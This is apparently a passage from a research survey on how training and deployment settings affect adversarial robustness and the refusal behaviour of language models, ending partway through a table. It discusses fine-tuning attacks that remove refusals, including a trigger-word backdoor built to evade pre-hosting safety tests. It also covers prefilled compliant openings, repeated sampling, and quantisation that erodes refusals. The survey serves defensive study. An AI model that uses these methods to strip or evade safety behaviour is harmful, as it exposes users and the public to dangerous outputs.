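The 8-point threshold also works only within a narrow range. Healthy runs never dipped by more than 6.5 points, and collapsing runs dipped by at least 9.6 in the first bad epoch. When Pan raised the threshold to 10 for one seed, the reset came an epoch later, and by then the average had also deteriorated. The run finished at 7.94%, compared with 50.61% at a threshold of 8.

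Pan's method also has to be retuned for each dataset. One term in its loss has a weight of 4.0 on CIFAR-10, but the same weight on CIFAR-100 gave a robust accuracy of 11.2%, compared with 25.5% to 27.15% for weights from 1.0 to 2.0. The usable range on CIFAR-100 is fairly wide, but it doesn't include the value that worked on CIFAR-10. Pan also notes that four runs without a collapse are consistent with a true collapse rate as high as 53%. In one failed run without the safeguard, accuracy on the held-out images stayed high while robustness on the test images disappeared, so the safeguard would not have detected this failure.

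Other remedies adapt the step size during training instead of keeping it fixed. *SORA* (2026) describes a family of these methods, some of which adapt it separately for each image. A developer using one has to tune any settings the method itself has.

*Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation* (2026) calls robust overfitting a central failure mode that early stopping and weight averaging only partly relieve. In *When Muon Optimizer Meets Adversarial Training*, Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026) compared optimisers, the rules that turn the loss gradient into changes to the weights. They trained a small network on CIFAR-10 and recorded its best and final robust accuracy.

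| Optimiser | Best | End of training |
|---|---|---|
| SGD | 45.81% | 41.73% |
| AdamW | 39.64% | 38.63% |
| Muon | 43.86% | 43.68% |

SGD works best if the developer stops training at the right time, and Muon works best if training runs to the end. Muon hardly overfitted here, but SGD still did better on ImageNet, which Yan and colleagues attribute to Muon's sensitivity to the learning rate. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) reports a similar benefit from BETA-AT, which reformulates the min-max problem. On CIFAR-10, BETA-AT's final model was about as robust as its best one, so the stopping time matters less, but its best model was only about as robust as those of older methods.

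The highest published scores also depend on extra data. According to *VanillaBench* (2026), the public leaderboard RobustBench includes 98 CIFAR-10 models from 2018 to 2024, tested at 8/255, and records which used extra training data. Pan and Yao point out that leading entries increasingly train on hundreds of millions of generated images, and also differ in network, schedule and optimiser. They warn that so much generated data may blur the line between training and test images and inflate the scores. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) notes that the quality of the images matters as well as the quantity. Weight decay alone can change a score by a few points, so a lead of that size on such a leaderboard is weak evidence for a training method.

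### Adversarial training of language models

For a language model, the outer step trains the model to refuse harmful requests even under attack. The inner attack can change the words of the prompt, the embeddings (the lists of numbers that represent each word inside the model), or the activations (the numbers that later layers compute from the embeddings). Changing words matches what real users can do but requires a slow search through combinations of words. Embeddings and activations vary continuously, so the attack can follow the gradient as it does with pixels.

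Most developers also need the model to stay helpful, which adds a second term:

min over θ of E[ max over δ of ℓ_refuse(harmful request, δ) ] + w E[ ℓ_help(harmless request) ]

The developer has to choose the perturbation size, the layer to attack and the loss weight w, as well as the settings used for images.

The perturbation size has no natural unit here. If a typical embedding has length 1 in one model and length 20 in another, a perturbation of length 0.5 is 50% of the embedding's length in the first model and 2.5% in the second. Activations also tend to grow from layer to layer, so a size that works at an early layer may have almost no effect at a late one. A developer who moves the attack to another layer therefore has to choose the size again.

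The perturbation size has a lower and an upper limit. If it is smaller than the distance between the embeddings of two words, the attack can't reproduce even a one-word change, and robustness to real prompts depends on how well the training generalises. If it is large enough to turn the representation of a harmful request into that of a harmless one, training pushes the model both to refuse and to answer the same input. Raising the loss weight w then shifts the balance from needless refusals towards harmful answers. For some models and layers, the lower limit may exceed the upper one, leaving no usable range.

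Robustness figures don't measure needless refusals, which were common in the model that Li and colleagues fine-tuned only on safety examples. A sweep therefore has to report the rate of needless refusals alongside the attack success rate at every setting.

Hyperparameter sweeps of this kind are hard to find. Wong, Pang, Ghiasi, Pan and their colleagues all experimented on image classifiers, and their safe values for step size or weight decay don't carry over to a language model. The experiments also don't show whether single-step attacks on embeddings cause the same sudden collapse. Developers can't count on a larger model to widen the range of safe values, because *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* summarises research showing that robustness does not consistently improve with the size of a language model.

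The missing sweeps would take a lot of compute but are feasible. Training on every combination of five perturbation sizes, three layers, four loss weights and three seeds would take 180 runs. Each model would then need testing with harmless requests and with attacks on the text of the prompt, because a model that resists changes to its embeddings may have learned to resist only the attack used in training.

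## Refusal training when the model is fine-tuned later

A model trained to refuse harmful requests has to keep refusing them after other people fine-tune it for a new task, whatever hyperparameters they choose. Researchers disagree about whether most of the damage to refusal training comes from the choice of hyperparameters or from fine-tuning itself.

### How often harmless fine-tuning weakens refusals

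Qi et al. (2023) fine-tuned Llama-2-7b-Chat on Alpaca for one epoch at learning rates of 2 × 10⁻⁵ and 5 × 10⁻⁵, with batch sizes from 16 to 128. The share of seriously harmful answers rose from 0.3% to between 15.8% and 46.4%, depending on the learning rate and batch size. The official recipe, which uses the lower rate and the largest batch size, produced 16.1%, close to the lowest result. If the safety limit were 5%, none of the tested settings would meet it.

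The damage generally grew with higher learning rates, which make each update larger, and with smaller batches, which mean more updates and noisier ones. One pass through Alpaca's roughly 50,000 examples takes about 390 updates at a batch size of 128 and about 3,100 at 16. Extra epochs did not reliably make the model more harmful.

The training data matter as much as these settings. In *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026) mostly kept the training recipe fixed and varied the data, the model and the seed. They used LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. They counted refusal as weakened if the share of harmful requests the model complied with rose by at least 10 percentage points. The table covers seven models with three seeds each.

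| Training data | Runs that weakened refusal | Median rise in compliance |
|---|---|---|
| Alpaca (general instructions) | 21 of 21 | 22 points |
| Dolly (general instructions) | 18 of 21 | 22 points |
| Code-Alpaca (coding instructions) | 15 of 21 | 15 points |

Fine-tuning on school mathematics or medical exam questions usually changed compliance with harmful requests by only a few points. The exception was OLMo-2-13B, whose compliance rose by 23 to 35 points after the mathematics training. *RefusalGuard* (2026) also reports substantial safety losses after LoRA training on the same mathematics problems in two models, one of them Llama-3.1-8B. That model continued to refuse harmful requests in Cao and colleagues' runs, so a fine-tuner can't assume that narrow, task-like data are safe.

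Fine-tuning on general instructions doesn't always weaken a model's safety. When Kim and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on 15,000 examples from ORCA, another instruction dataset, the attack success rate was 0%, although a similar amount of Dolly data had weakened the model's safety substantially. The researchers measured how closely each dataset resembled a set of safety examples, but even ORCA's score was so low that they doubted similarity could explain the difference.

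The random seed adds further uncertainty. In Cao and colleagues' study, harmful compliance typically varied by 5 points across three runs that differed only in their seed, and in one case by 26. For 4 of the 40 pairs of model and dataset, refusal was weakened, by the study's definition, with some seeds but not others.

### Whether better settings prevent the damage

Kim and colleagues argue that poor optimisation choices cause much of the loss of safety, so fine-tuning on harmless data need not make a model unsafe. They varied the learning rate, the batch size, the number of epochs and gradient accumulation, which adds up the gradients from several batches before each update. For Llama-2 fine-tuned on Dolly, the best combination cut the attack success rate from 15.96% to 4.62% and raised the usefulness score from 4.46 to 4.89 out of 10.

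They repeated the comparison with two other models, and also tried averaging the weights during training.

| Model | Ordinary settings | Tuned settings | Averaged weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B | 15.96% | 4.62% | 2.50% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 63.46% | 13.27% | 3.08% |
| Phi-3 3B | 49.04% | 18.27% | 1.54% |

Tuning lowered every model's failure rate, but only Llama-2's ended below 5%. The researchers appear to have chosen the tuned settings using the same 520 harmful requests on which they report this result, and the gain was smaller on other tests. On disguised harmful requests, the tuned Llama-2 model still failed 48.9% of the time, compared with 57.5% at ordinary settings. Its score on complicated but harmless requests fell from 80.5% to 74.8%, so some of the apparent gain in safety may be general reluctance to answer.

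Part of the improvement came from correcting a weak baseline. Kim and colleagues' ordinary recipe used a batch size of 8 on each of two processors, far below the 128 in the official recipe. But Qi and colleagues used 128 and their model still became much more harmful, so a large batch is clearly not enough on its own. The two studies used different judges and test requests, so their percentages aren't directly comparable.

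The effect of training for more epochs depended on the learning rate. At 5 × 10⁻⁵, the attack success rate stayed high however long training continued. At 2 × 10⁻⁵, it fell from 15.56% to 8.56% with more epochs, so stopping early to limit the damage could leave the model less safe than continuing would.

### Averaging the weights

Weight averaging is meant to give the fine-tuner most of this benefit without a search. Let w_t be the model's weights after training step t, and let a_t be their running average, which starts at the original weights. Kim and colleagues give the update as

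a_t = η a_{t−1} + (1 − η) w_t

The momentum η controls how slowly the average changes. After t steps, the original weights make up a share η^t of the average. With η = 0.999, that share is still about 41% after 900 steps, roughly one pass through Dolly at a batch size of 16. The averaged model would then be much closer to the original than the fine-tuned model is.

Kim and colleagues tested much lower values of η, between 0.01 and 0.4, yet safety improved greatly as η rose. The formula can't explain this, because at η = 0.25 the original weights' share falls below 0.1% after five steps, so the average is almost identical to the newest weights. Continuing training from the average at each step wouldn't help much either, since for a given update this has the same effect as lowering the learning rate by a quarter.

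The researchers' code may do something different, such as repeatedly mixing in the original weights, which would keep the model much closer to its starting point. Anyone adopting the method should check the code before copying a value of η.

In a simpler experiment from the same study, Kim and colleagues avoided this problem by blending the fine-tuned model with the original one in different proportions. An equal blend brought the attack success rate below 3%, while usefulness stayed fairly steady. The fine-tuner can try several proportions without retraining, but still has to measure safety to choose between them.

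### The safety basin

Keeping the weights near their starting point should help if refusals survive small changes and disappear after larger ones. Peng, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Navigating the Safety Landscape*, found this pattern in four open models. They took a model's weights θ, picked a random direction d scaled to the size of each layer, and measured the attack success rate of

θ + αd

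for a range of distances α. The rate stayed low near α = 0 and then jumped almost like a step. General ability behaved differently, declining gradually from its peak at α = 0. This region of low attack success is the safety basin on which Kim and colleagues built their explanation.

The paper also proposes a measure called VISAGE, which averages the margin of safety over different distances and directions of weight change. It can distinguish models that look equally safe in an ordinary test. Before any change to the weights, all four models had attack success rates of 2.5% or less. Llama-2-7B-chat had the lowest, at 0.19%, but Llama-3-8B-instruct had the best VISAGE score. A developer could calculate this score before release to estimate how much fine-tuning a model can undergo and remain safe, without knowing what data customers will use.

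The useful finding is that the basin, the region where the model is safe, has some width and a sharp edge. A fine-tuned model stays safe inside the basin almost by definition. Random directions are also an imperfect guide to fine-tuning, because the training data determine the directions in which fine-tuning moves the weights.

In *AsFT*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that the safety basin is far wider in some directions than in others. They subtracted the weights of a model without safety training from those of its safety-trained version, and called the result the alignment direction. They then measured how far they could move the weights before safety failed, both along this direction and along the one in which training on harmful data moves them.

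| Model | Tolerance along the alignment direction | Tolerance along the harmful direction | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 | 0.1287 | 0.0099 | 13 |
| Qwen-2 | 0.6594 | 0.0149 | 44 |
| Gemma-2 | 0.3069 | 0.0046 | 67 |

Their method adds a penalty to the fine-tuning loss:

total loss = task loss + λ × (size of the change outside the alignment direction)²

Values of λ from 0.1 to 10 reduced harmful answers without hurting accuracy. The method also worked across a wider range of learning rates than two earlier defences, which relied on safety examples and worked only within a narrow range.

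However, these results provide little evidence about harmless fine-tuning. In most of Yang and colleagues' tests, a tenth of the training examples were harmful. When they used only clean data from a news classification task, the model gave harmful answers 2.4% of the time after ordinary fine-tuning and 1.6% with their method, so there was little damage to prevent.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) give more direct evidence in *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring*. They fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on 5,000 Dolly examples and tracked how far its weights moved in a direction they had obtained by training on harmful data. At first the weights moved quickly, but a safety score from a reward model fell only from about 5 to 4. The weights then moved more slowly, while the score dropped below 1. A basin with an edge would produce this pattern. A fine-tuner who checks safety early in training may therefore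 see only a small decline just before a much larger one.

### Two explanations from 2026

Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, describe fragility as an intrinsic property of fine-tuning, which seems to contradict Kim and colleagues. Their argument has four steps:

1. Safety is sensitive to a small number of directions in weight space. Moving a distance s along them causes damage proportional to λs², where λ measures how sharply safety falls.
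2. A harmless task at first pushes the weights almost at right angles to those directions, so little seems to go wrong.
3. The push changes direction as the weights move. If the task's loss curves towards the sensitive directions with strength γ, then s grows in proportion to γt², where t is training time.
4. Substituting this into the first step gives damage proportional to λγ²t⁴.

Doubling the training time would multiply the damage by 16. A method that removes harmful movement only at the start would fail, because the harmful movement develops later.

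The theorem is weaker than the claim of inevitability. It assumes that the original model is perfectly aligned and that the curvature condition holds, and it applies only early in training. It also does not rule out Kim and colleagues' remedy. For a fixed number of steps, training time in this theory is proportional to the learning rate, so halving the rate would cut the predicted damage sixteenfold. Experiments are needed to determine whether the model can learn its task before the damage becomes serious.

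Springer and colleagues tested a score for how much the weights had moved in sensitive directions. The score distinguished most harmful datasets from harmless ones when all the weights were trained, but it did not track harm under LoRA. They suspect that LoRA's restricted updates require a measure that includes curvature, which would take too much computation.

*When Safety Routing Breaks* proposes that a fine-tuned model can still recognise harmful requests, but that fine-tuning disrupts the late layers that turn recognition into refusal. To test this, the researchers inserted a safety-trained model's final-layer activations into its fine-tuned version, which restored 96.9% of the original preference for refusal over compliant wording. Starting each answer with a phrase such as "I'm sorry" also cut the attack success rate from 59.6% to 2.1% for one model, and from 85.7% to 34.9% for another.

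Cao and colleagues found further support by training linear classifiers on each original model's activations to separate harmful from harmless requests, then applying them unchanged to 138 fine-tuned models. At the last word of the request, the classifiers still separated the two almost perfectly, even in a model that complied with 91.7% of harmful requests. This shows that information about harmfulness is still present, though not that the model uses it. Just before the answer began, the separation had shrunk to a median of 38% of its original size in models with weakened refusal, compared with 87% in the others.

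This account is compatible with a safety basin, since small weight changes in late layers could be enough to leave the basin. It also suggests that repair should take little data. In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, 10 safety examples returned the attack success rate to 0% after fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples, and 50 did so after fine-tuning on 5,000.

The same study helps test how much damage comes from bad settings. The researchers trained all the weights for five epochs at a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁵, where Kim and colleagues also saw persistent damage. With 5,000 Alpaca examples, the attack success rate against Llama-3.1-8B rose from 6.2% to 71.2%. The model's score on MMLU, a four-option test of general knowledge, fell from 68.6% to 28.0%, close to the 25% expected from guessing. Most fine-tuners would notice this drop and choose different settings.

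LoRA gave a more worrying result. The model's MMLU score stayed at 65.3%, but its attack success rate reached 44.8%. The attack success rate had been 2.4% after only 100 examples, so a safety test on a small trial run would have been misleading. The LoRA runs used a single learning rate, and a lower one might have preserved more refusals. But with the MMLU score unchanged, a fine-tuner who checked only general ability would have had no reason to try one.

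### Choosing settings by task performance

Vishnubhotla and colleagues argue that researchers should choose the settings that work best on the fine-tuning task before measuring safety. Since fine-tuners usually choose settings this way, the result describes models that people are likely to use. This method also allows a fair comparison of defences. Otherwise, a researcher can make ordinary fine-tuning look dangerous, or a defence look effective, by picking settings that nobody would use.

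The study fine-tuned four models, with 1 to 8 billion parameters, on five datasets. For each combination of model and dataset, it tried four LoRA configurations, combining two sizes of adapter (the added weights) with two choices of which layers to adapt. It saved the model after each of five epochs and tested every saved version on 1,840 harmful questions.

The share of harmful answers generally rose during the first two epochs and then declined. Accuracy on the task was usually highest at the end, so someone who chose the most accurate model would tend to avoid the period when harm was highest. The table shows this share before fine-tuning and at the most accurate setting for two of the datasets.

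| Model | Before | School mathematics | Science questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1B | 9.4% | 11.2% | 10.8% |
| Llama 8B | 5.1% | 6.9% | 3.6% |
| Qwen 4B | 27.0% | 8.5% | 14.2% |
| Qwen 8B | 6.8% | 7.0% | 5.7% |

Choosing by accuracy never raised harm by more than two points here, and it made some models safer. The results were less clear for datasets with one-word or one-letter answers, where the judge often marked meaningless answers as unsafe. Vishnubhotla and colleagues therefore recommend reporting perplexity, a measure of how improbable the text is under another language model, alongside every safety result. High perplexity suggests that the answers may be incoherent.

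The comparison of defences shows why the order of these steps matters. SafeLoRA adjusts the changes made by fine-tuning to fit the alignment direction. On Qwen 8B after the science training, the safest version of SafeLoRA lowered accuracy from 77.7% to 67.8% and raised the rate of harmful answers from 5.7% to 6.6%. A comparison against poorly chosen LoRA settings could have hidden both losses.

The early rise in harm may also explain some of the disagreement between studies. Qi and colleagues' main results come from a single epoch, and Cao and colleagues trained on only 1,600 examples, so both may have measured models near their least safe point. But longer training does not reliably reduce the harm, since the LoRA run that reached 44.8% in *When Safety Routing Breaks* also lasted five epochs.

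Choosing by accuracy also requires a task with correct answers. Alpaca and Dolly have no accuracy measure, and instruction datasets like these did the most damage in Cao and colleagues' experiments. A fine-tuner could use a general usefulness score instead, but that doesn't always select the safer model. In Kim and colleagues' results, the tuned model on Dolly was both safer and more useful. On Alpaca, tuning cut the attack success rate from 18.46% to 8.08% but lowered usefulness from 4.98 to 4.67, so choosing by usefulness alone would have kept the less safe model.

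Kim and colleagues are therefore right that harmless fine-tuning does not have to destroy refusals, at least for the models and datasets they tested. But their result gives little assurance about models that other people fine-tune. Finding the safe settings takes a hyperparameter sweep, a set of harmful requests and a reliable judge of the model's responses, and a company adapting a model to answer billing questions may have none of these. Unless the fine-tuner measures safety, the model's developer should expect results closer to those from Cao and colleagues' fixed recipe than to those from Kim and colleagues' best one.

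### What a fine-tuning service can enforce

A company that fine-tunes models for its customers runs the training, so it can search once for hyperparameters that preserve refusals and use them for every customer. It can cap the learning rate, set a minimum batch size and allow only LoRA. These limits have to work for the most damaging data that customers are likely to upload, and may slow learning for everyone else.

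The company can also add safety examples to the customer's data. Qi and colleagues tried this with GPT-3.5 Turbo. Training on Alpaca had raised the model's share of seriously harmful answers from 5.5% to 31.8%. Adding 250 safety examples reduced the share to 21.8%, and adding 1,000 was no better, at 22.1%. The recovery in *When Safety Routing Breaks* was much stronger, but the models there were trained on safety examples after the harmless data, and both the models and the tests were different. With either method, the company needs to check whether the model refuses harmless requests.

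A more elaborate option is to control each update. *SafeGrad* (Yi, Li and colleagues, 2025) calculates one gradient from the customer's data and another from a small set of safety examples. If the two point in opposing directions, the method removes the opposing part of the customer's gradient and then adds the safety gradient. When 5% to 25% of the customer's examples were harmful, the average share of harmful answers fell from 49.4% to 4.0%, with almost no loss of accuracy.

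However, Yi and colleagues found no conflict between the gradients on purely harmless data, so the removal step would have little to remove, and any protection would have to come from the added safety gradient. *When Safety Routing Breaks* is consistent with this. Attack success rates were still above 52% after fine-tuning on the 100 Alpaca examples that conflicted least with safety.

Screening the customer's data has a similar weakness, because harmless data should pass. It also missed harmful data in 2023, when OpenAI's moderation tool flagged only 17 of 100 harmful instructions that Qi and colleagues used for fine-tuning.

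Testing each finished model before hosting it is the most direct safeguard against accidental damage. It also deals with variation between seeds, because the company tests the exact model that the customer will use. Testing is weaker against a customer who wants to evade it. Qi and colleagues trained GPT-3.5 Turbo to comply with harmful requests only when they included three particular words. The model gave seriously harmful answers to 4.2% of test requests without those words and 63.3% of requests with them.

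### When the weights are public

Developers can't enforce any of these measures once anyone can download the weights. They can still influence careful users by publishing a tested fine-tuning recipe, a hyperparameter sweep that shows where refusals fail, and a small set of safety examples to use after fine-tuning. Qi and colleagues suggest that open training software could mix in safety data by default, which would also help users who never think about safety.

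Default hyperparameters that preserve refusals don't stop someone who wants to remove them. Kim and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2 on ten examples designed to make it obey every instruction. The attack success rate was 45.77% at ordinary settings and 0% at tuned ones. A fine-tuning service could impose the tuned settings, but an attacker with the weights would choose others. Qi and colleagues raised Llama-2's share of seriously harmful answers from 0.3% to 50% with five updates on ten openly harmful examples. Preventing such attacks would take safeguards designed to withstand deliberate fine-tuning.

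## Settings changed at deployment: sampling, compression and prompt format

A model's refusals can change even if nobody trains it further, because hosts and users choose the sampling, compression and prompt settings.

### Temperature and cut-offs

A language model writes one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. It gives each possible token i a score z_i, and the software turns the scores into probabilities:

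p_i = exp(z_i/T) / Σ_j exp(z_j/T)

Raising the temperature, T, gives unlikely tokens a better chance of being picked. At T = 0, the software always picks the highest-scoring token, which is called greedy decoding.

Suppose a model can begin its answer to a harmful request with one of only two tokens. One always leads to a refusal and the other always leads to a harmful answer. If the harmful token has a probability of 2% at T = 1, then 50 independent samples include at least one harmful answer with probability 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or about 64%.

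| Temperature | Harmful answer in one sample | At least one in 50 samples |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 0.04% | 2% |
| 0.7 | 0.4% | 17% |
| 1 | 2% | 64% |
| 1.5 | 7% | 97% |

A tester who uses greedy decoding would see only refusals, however often they repeated the test, but a user who kept trying at a temperature of 1 would probably get a harmful answer.

Sampling one answer to each of many requests at T = 1 measures the average risk but not how it is spread across requests. If 10 of 500 requests draw harmful answers, the model may always comply with those 10 and refuse the rest, or it may comply with each request 2% of the time. A user who tried each request 50 times would get harmful answers to 10 requests in the first case and about 318 in the second.

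Hosts often discard unlikely tokens before sampling. Top-p sampling keeps the most likely tokens until their probabilities add up to at least p. In the example at T = 1, a cut-off of 0.95 removes the harmful opening, while 0.99 leaves it in. A test at one cut-off can therefore be weak evidence of how the model behaves at the other.

### Refusals across temperatures and seeds

Larsen's experiment with 876 harmful requests also measured how often changing only the seed changed the type of response. Averaged over the four models, this happened for 7.8% of requests at T = 0 and 19.4% at T = 1. Yet full compliance was lowest at T = 1, at 3.0% of answers, perhaps because some answers no longer made sense. Average compliance alone would therefore not have shown that responses became less consistent at the higher temperature.

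Greedy decoding did not make the results fully repeatable. Qwen 2.5 7B gave identical text in all five runs for only 17.6% of requests, probably because of small rounding differences when the hardware processes many requests together. The judge also sometimes labelled identical answers differently.

The instability was concentrated in certain kinds of request. The Llama model gave substantially inconsistent responses to 89.3% of requests involving copyright, but to none of the 15 about self-harm. The overall rate therefore doesn't reliably indicate how consistently a model responds to the most dangerous requests.

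Larsen recommends at least three samples per request, and ten or more for decisions about deployment. These numbers are enough to find a model's usual response, but not a rare harmful one. If a model gives a harmful answer 2% of the time, ten samples will miss it about 82% of the time, and a tester needs 149 samples for a 95% chance of seeing it.

Raising the temperature affects models differently. Fraser and colleagues tested their fine-tuned models on 440 harmful requests at temperatures of 0 and 0.7. The Llama models were more harmful on average at 0.7, though the ranges across training seeds overlapped considerably. The Mistral models showed no clear difference. The tests at 0.7 discarded any token less than a tenth as likely as the top one. This cut-off would remove the harmful opening in the example above, so the effect of temperature could be larger without it.

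### Why the first few tokens matter so much

Small changes in sampling can have large effects if a refusal depends on how the answer begins. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2025) argue in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* that this dependence is common. They call it shallow safety alignment when safety training mainly changes the probabilities of the first few output tokens.

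Llama-2-7B-Chat began its answers to 96.1% of 330 harmful requests with "I cannot" or "I apologize". Even a model without safety training will usually continue a refusal once it has begun. In the version of Llama-2-7B without safety training, the share of harmful answers fell from 68.6% to 16.4% when researchers started each answer with "I cannot", and to 2.1% when they started it with "I apologize, but I cannot".

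They then compared models with and without safety training, token by token, on harmful answers. The KL divergence between the two was much larger for the first few tokens than for later ones. Safety training had made a harmful opening unlikely but had much less effect on what would follow it.

In symbols, if h is a harmful answer to request x and h₁ is its first token,

P(h | x) = P(h₁ | x) × P(rest of h | x, h₁)

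Training can bring the product close to zero by shrinking only the first factor. Qi and colleagues suggest two reasons why this happens. People who write example refusals don't begin them with harmful text, and in RLHF a model that has learned to open with a refusal almost never produces a harmful opening that the reward model could penalise.

Their remedy is to train on "safety recovery examples", in which an answer starts harmfully and then switches to a refusal. With h_≤k as the first k tokens of the harmful answer and r as the refusal, training minimises

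α E[−log π(r | x, h_≤k)] + (1 − α) E[−log π(y′ | x′)]

The second term uses harmless requests x′ and the original model's answers y′ to preserve the model's usefulness. The researchers set α to 0.2 and used 256 safety examples. k was 0 half the time, which gives an ordinary refusal, and otherwise a random number from 1 to 100. The table shows attack success rates for Llama-2-7B-Chat on the 330 requests.

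| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Answer starts with 5 harmful tokens | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| Answer starts with 40 harmful tokens | 57.0% | 4.5% |
| Repeated sampling at varied settings | 54.9% | 11.3% |
| Optimised text added to the request | 36.5% | 18.4% |

The third row matters most for deployment settings. The original model gave no harmful answers in an ordinary test, but varying only the temperature and cut-offs produced harmful answers to more than half of the requests. The extra training greatly reduced this weakness without eliminating it.

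The method appears to make the model only slightly less useful. The model's score on a test of general helpfulness fell from 51.8 to 49.5, and its scores in mathematics, coding and general knowledge barely changed. However, none of these tests measures needless refusals. The method also adds settings to choose, including α and the largest value of k.

Qi and colleagues also propose a fine-tuning method that restricts changes to the first five tokens much more tightly than changes to later ones. With this method, Llama-2's attack success rate after fine-tuning on a harmless summarisation task was 3.2%, compared with 23.4% after ordinary fine-tuning, and its summaries were almost as good. On school mathematics, the method gave lower accuracy than ordinary fine-tuning (37.4% compared with 41.7%) and a much smaller gain in safety, because ordinary fine-tuning had done little damage to safety.

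### Compressing the weights

Quantisation compresses a model by rounding its weights. Suppose a group of weights lies between −0.15 and 0.15. With 4 bits, each weight can take one of 16 evenly spaced values, so rounding changes it by up to 0.01. With 8 bits, there are 256 possible values, and the largest change is about 0.0006.

Rounding to 4 bits often makes little difference to safety. Kharinaev, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating the Impact of Quantization Methods on the Safety and Reliability*, had five language experts judge answers to 1,067 difficult safety questions. The experts rated 90.6% of Llama-3.1-8B's answers as safe at full precision and 90.8% after 4-bit compression with the QUIK method. With a different method at 2 bits, the share rated safe fell to 78.8%, partly because more answers were gibberish.

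The best compression method depended on the model. The table shows the share of answers to the same questions that an automated judge rated safe.

| Model | Full precision | 4-bit AWQ | 4-bit QUIK |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 93.1% | 89.5% | 93.3% |
| Mistral-7B | 84.8% | 83.1% | 76.4% |

Someone who chose QUIK because it preserved Llama's safety would have lost more than eight points with Mistral.

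Larger comparisons give different results on how often compression makes models less safe. In *The Joint Effect of Quantization and Sampling Temperature on LLM Safety Alignment*, Prasad and Pal (2026) tested nine models at three levels of precision and six temperatures, collecting about 322,000 answers. Compression to 4 bits left the attack success rate the same or lower for seven of the nine models. The clearest exception was SmolLM3-3B, which was already the least safe model and whose attack success rate rose from 18.5% to 36.0%.

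In *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization*, Kadadekar (2026) tested 51 combinations of model and format and found more damage. In seven of the 11 versions made with AWQ or GPTQ, two common 4-bit methods, the refusal rate for harmful requests fell by 12 to 68 percentage points while text quality held steady or improved. The refusal rate changed by less than 3 points in versions with about 5, 6 or 8 bits per weight in GGUF, a file format popular for running models on personal computers. The two studies used different models and measures, so their results need not conflict.

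Checking the compressed model's text quality would catch only some of these failures. In the worst case, a 1-billion-parameter Llama model, the quality score rose by 8.5 points, enough to make a careful tester look further. But in a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, refusal fell by 20.9 points with no change in the quality score.

In *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*, Kaya (2026) compared three small models with their 4-bit versions to find out why compression affects models so differently. One test used 400 prompts written to get around refusals. In the other, Kaya supplied the first eight tokens of a compliant answer to each of 562 harmful requests. The table shows how many percentage points compression added to the compliance rate.

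| Model | Model starts the answer | Compliant start supplied |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | −10.3 | 0.0 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | −2.3 | +6.2 |
| Qwen3-4B | +3.8 | −1.6 |

Only the 10.3-point fall and the 6.2-point rise were statistically significant. The compressed Llama model also refused harmless requests written in the same style 5.7 points more often, so it was not simply safer. Its refusal rate on plain harmless requests hardly changed.

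Kaya then added random errors of the same size as the rounding errors to the two affected models. Across six random versions of each, the average effect was close to zero. Scaling the real rounding errors up or down changed compliance roughly in proportion. The effect therefore seems to depend on the specific errors a compression method makes in a given model. Another 4-bit format, Q4_K_M, had no significant effect on either model. Testers therefore can't judge safety from the number of bits alone and have to test each compressed version.

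That test needs a baseline for ordinary variation. In the same study, 8-bit compression caused no significant change in the rate of harmful answers when Kaya supplied the start, but it still changed the judge's verdict on 3% to 10% of individual requests. A few changed answers are therefore not evidence of damage unless more change in one direction than in the other.

Compression may also weaken a model's resistance to attacks. *Jagged Robustness* (2026) reports attack text that increased harmful compliance in a compressed Qwen3 model but not in the original. The evidence is limited because the study covered one model family and many of the answers only appeared to comply. Kaya also cites earlier work showing that someone can deliberately build a model that behaves well at full precision and badly after compression, which testing only the original would not reveal.

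### Compressing the model's working memory

A host can also compress the key-value cache, which stores intermediate results from the conversation so the model doesn't have to recompute them for each new token. Compressing the cache leaves the weights unchanged, so a check of the model file would not detect it.

Xu, Kumarappan and Zhou (2026), in *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization*, tested 11 models with up to 72 billion parameters on 1,894 prompts. With the cache quantized to 4 bits, Qwen-2.5-7B complied with 90.3% of the prompts it had originally refused, and Mistral-7B with 15.2%. Mistral's perplexity rose by only 3%, so a host who monitored only perplexity would have had almost no warning. Gemma-2-9B lost only 0.8% of its refusals at 3 bits but 91.8% at 2 bits, so its safe range ended abruptly.

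8-bit cache formats differed widely in how many of Qwen's refusals they removed. Two formats in widely used serving software removed 30.3% and 7.1%, while a simulated format with evenly spaced values removed only 0.2%. Kaya's advice to use 8 bits where memory allows applies to weights, and these results show that it doesn't carry over to the cache.

Xu and colleagues recovered up to 97% of the lost refusals by keeping the most sensitive layers at full precision or rounding smaller groups of numbers separately. The method that worked varied by model, so the host still has to test the repaired version.

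### System prompts and chat templates

The system prompt contains standing instructions that the host places before the user's request. The chat template marks where each message begins and ends. Both affect the context in which the model generates the first tokens of its answer. If the host lets users write the beginning of the answer, they control those tokens directly.

In *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness*, Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2025) ran the same automated attack on Llama-3.1-8B with small changes to the set-up. Each row after the first in the table below changes one thing from the first row.

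| Set-up | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Meta's template, with system prompt | 77% |
| Template from a common software library | 85% |
| Weights compressed to 8 bits | 71% |
| No system prompt | 47% |

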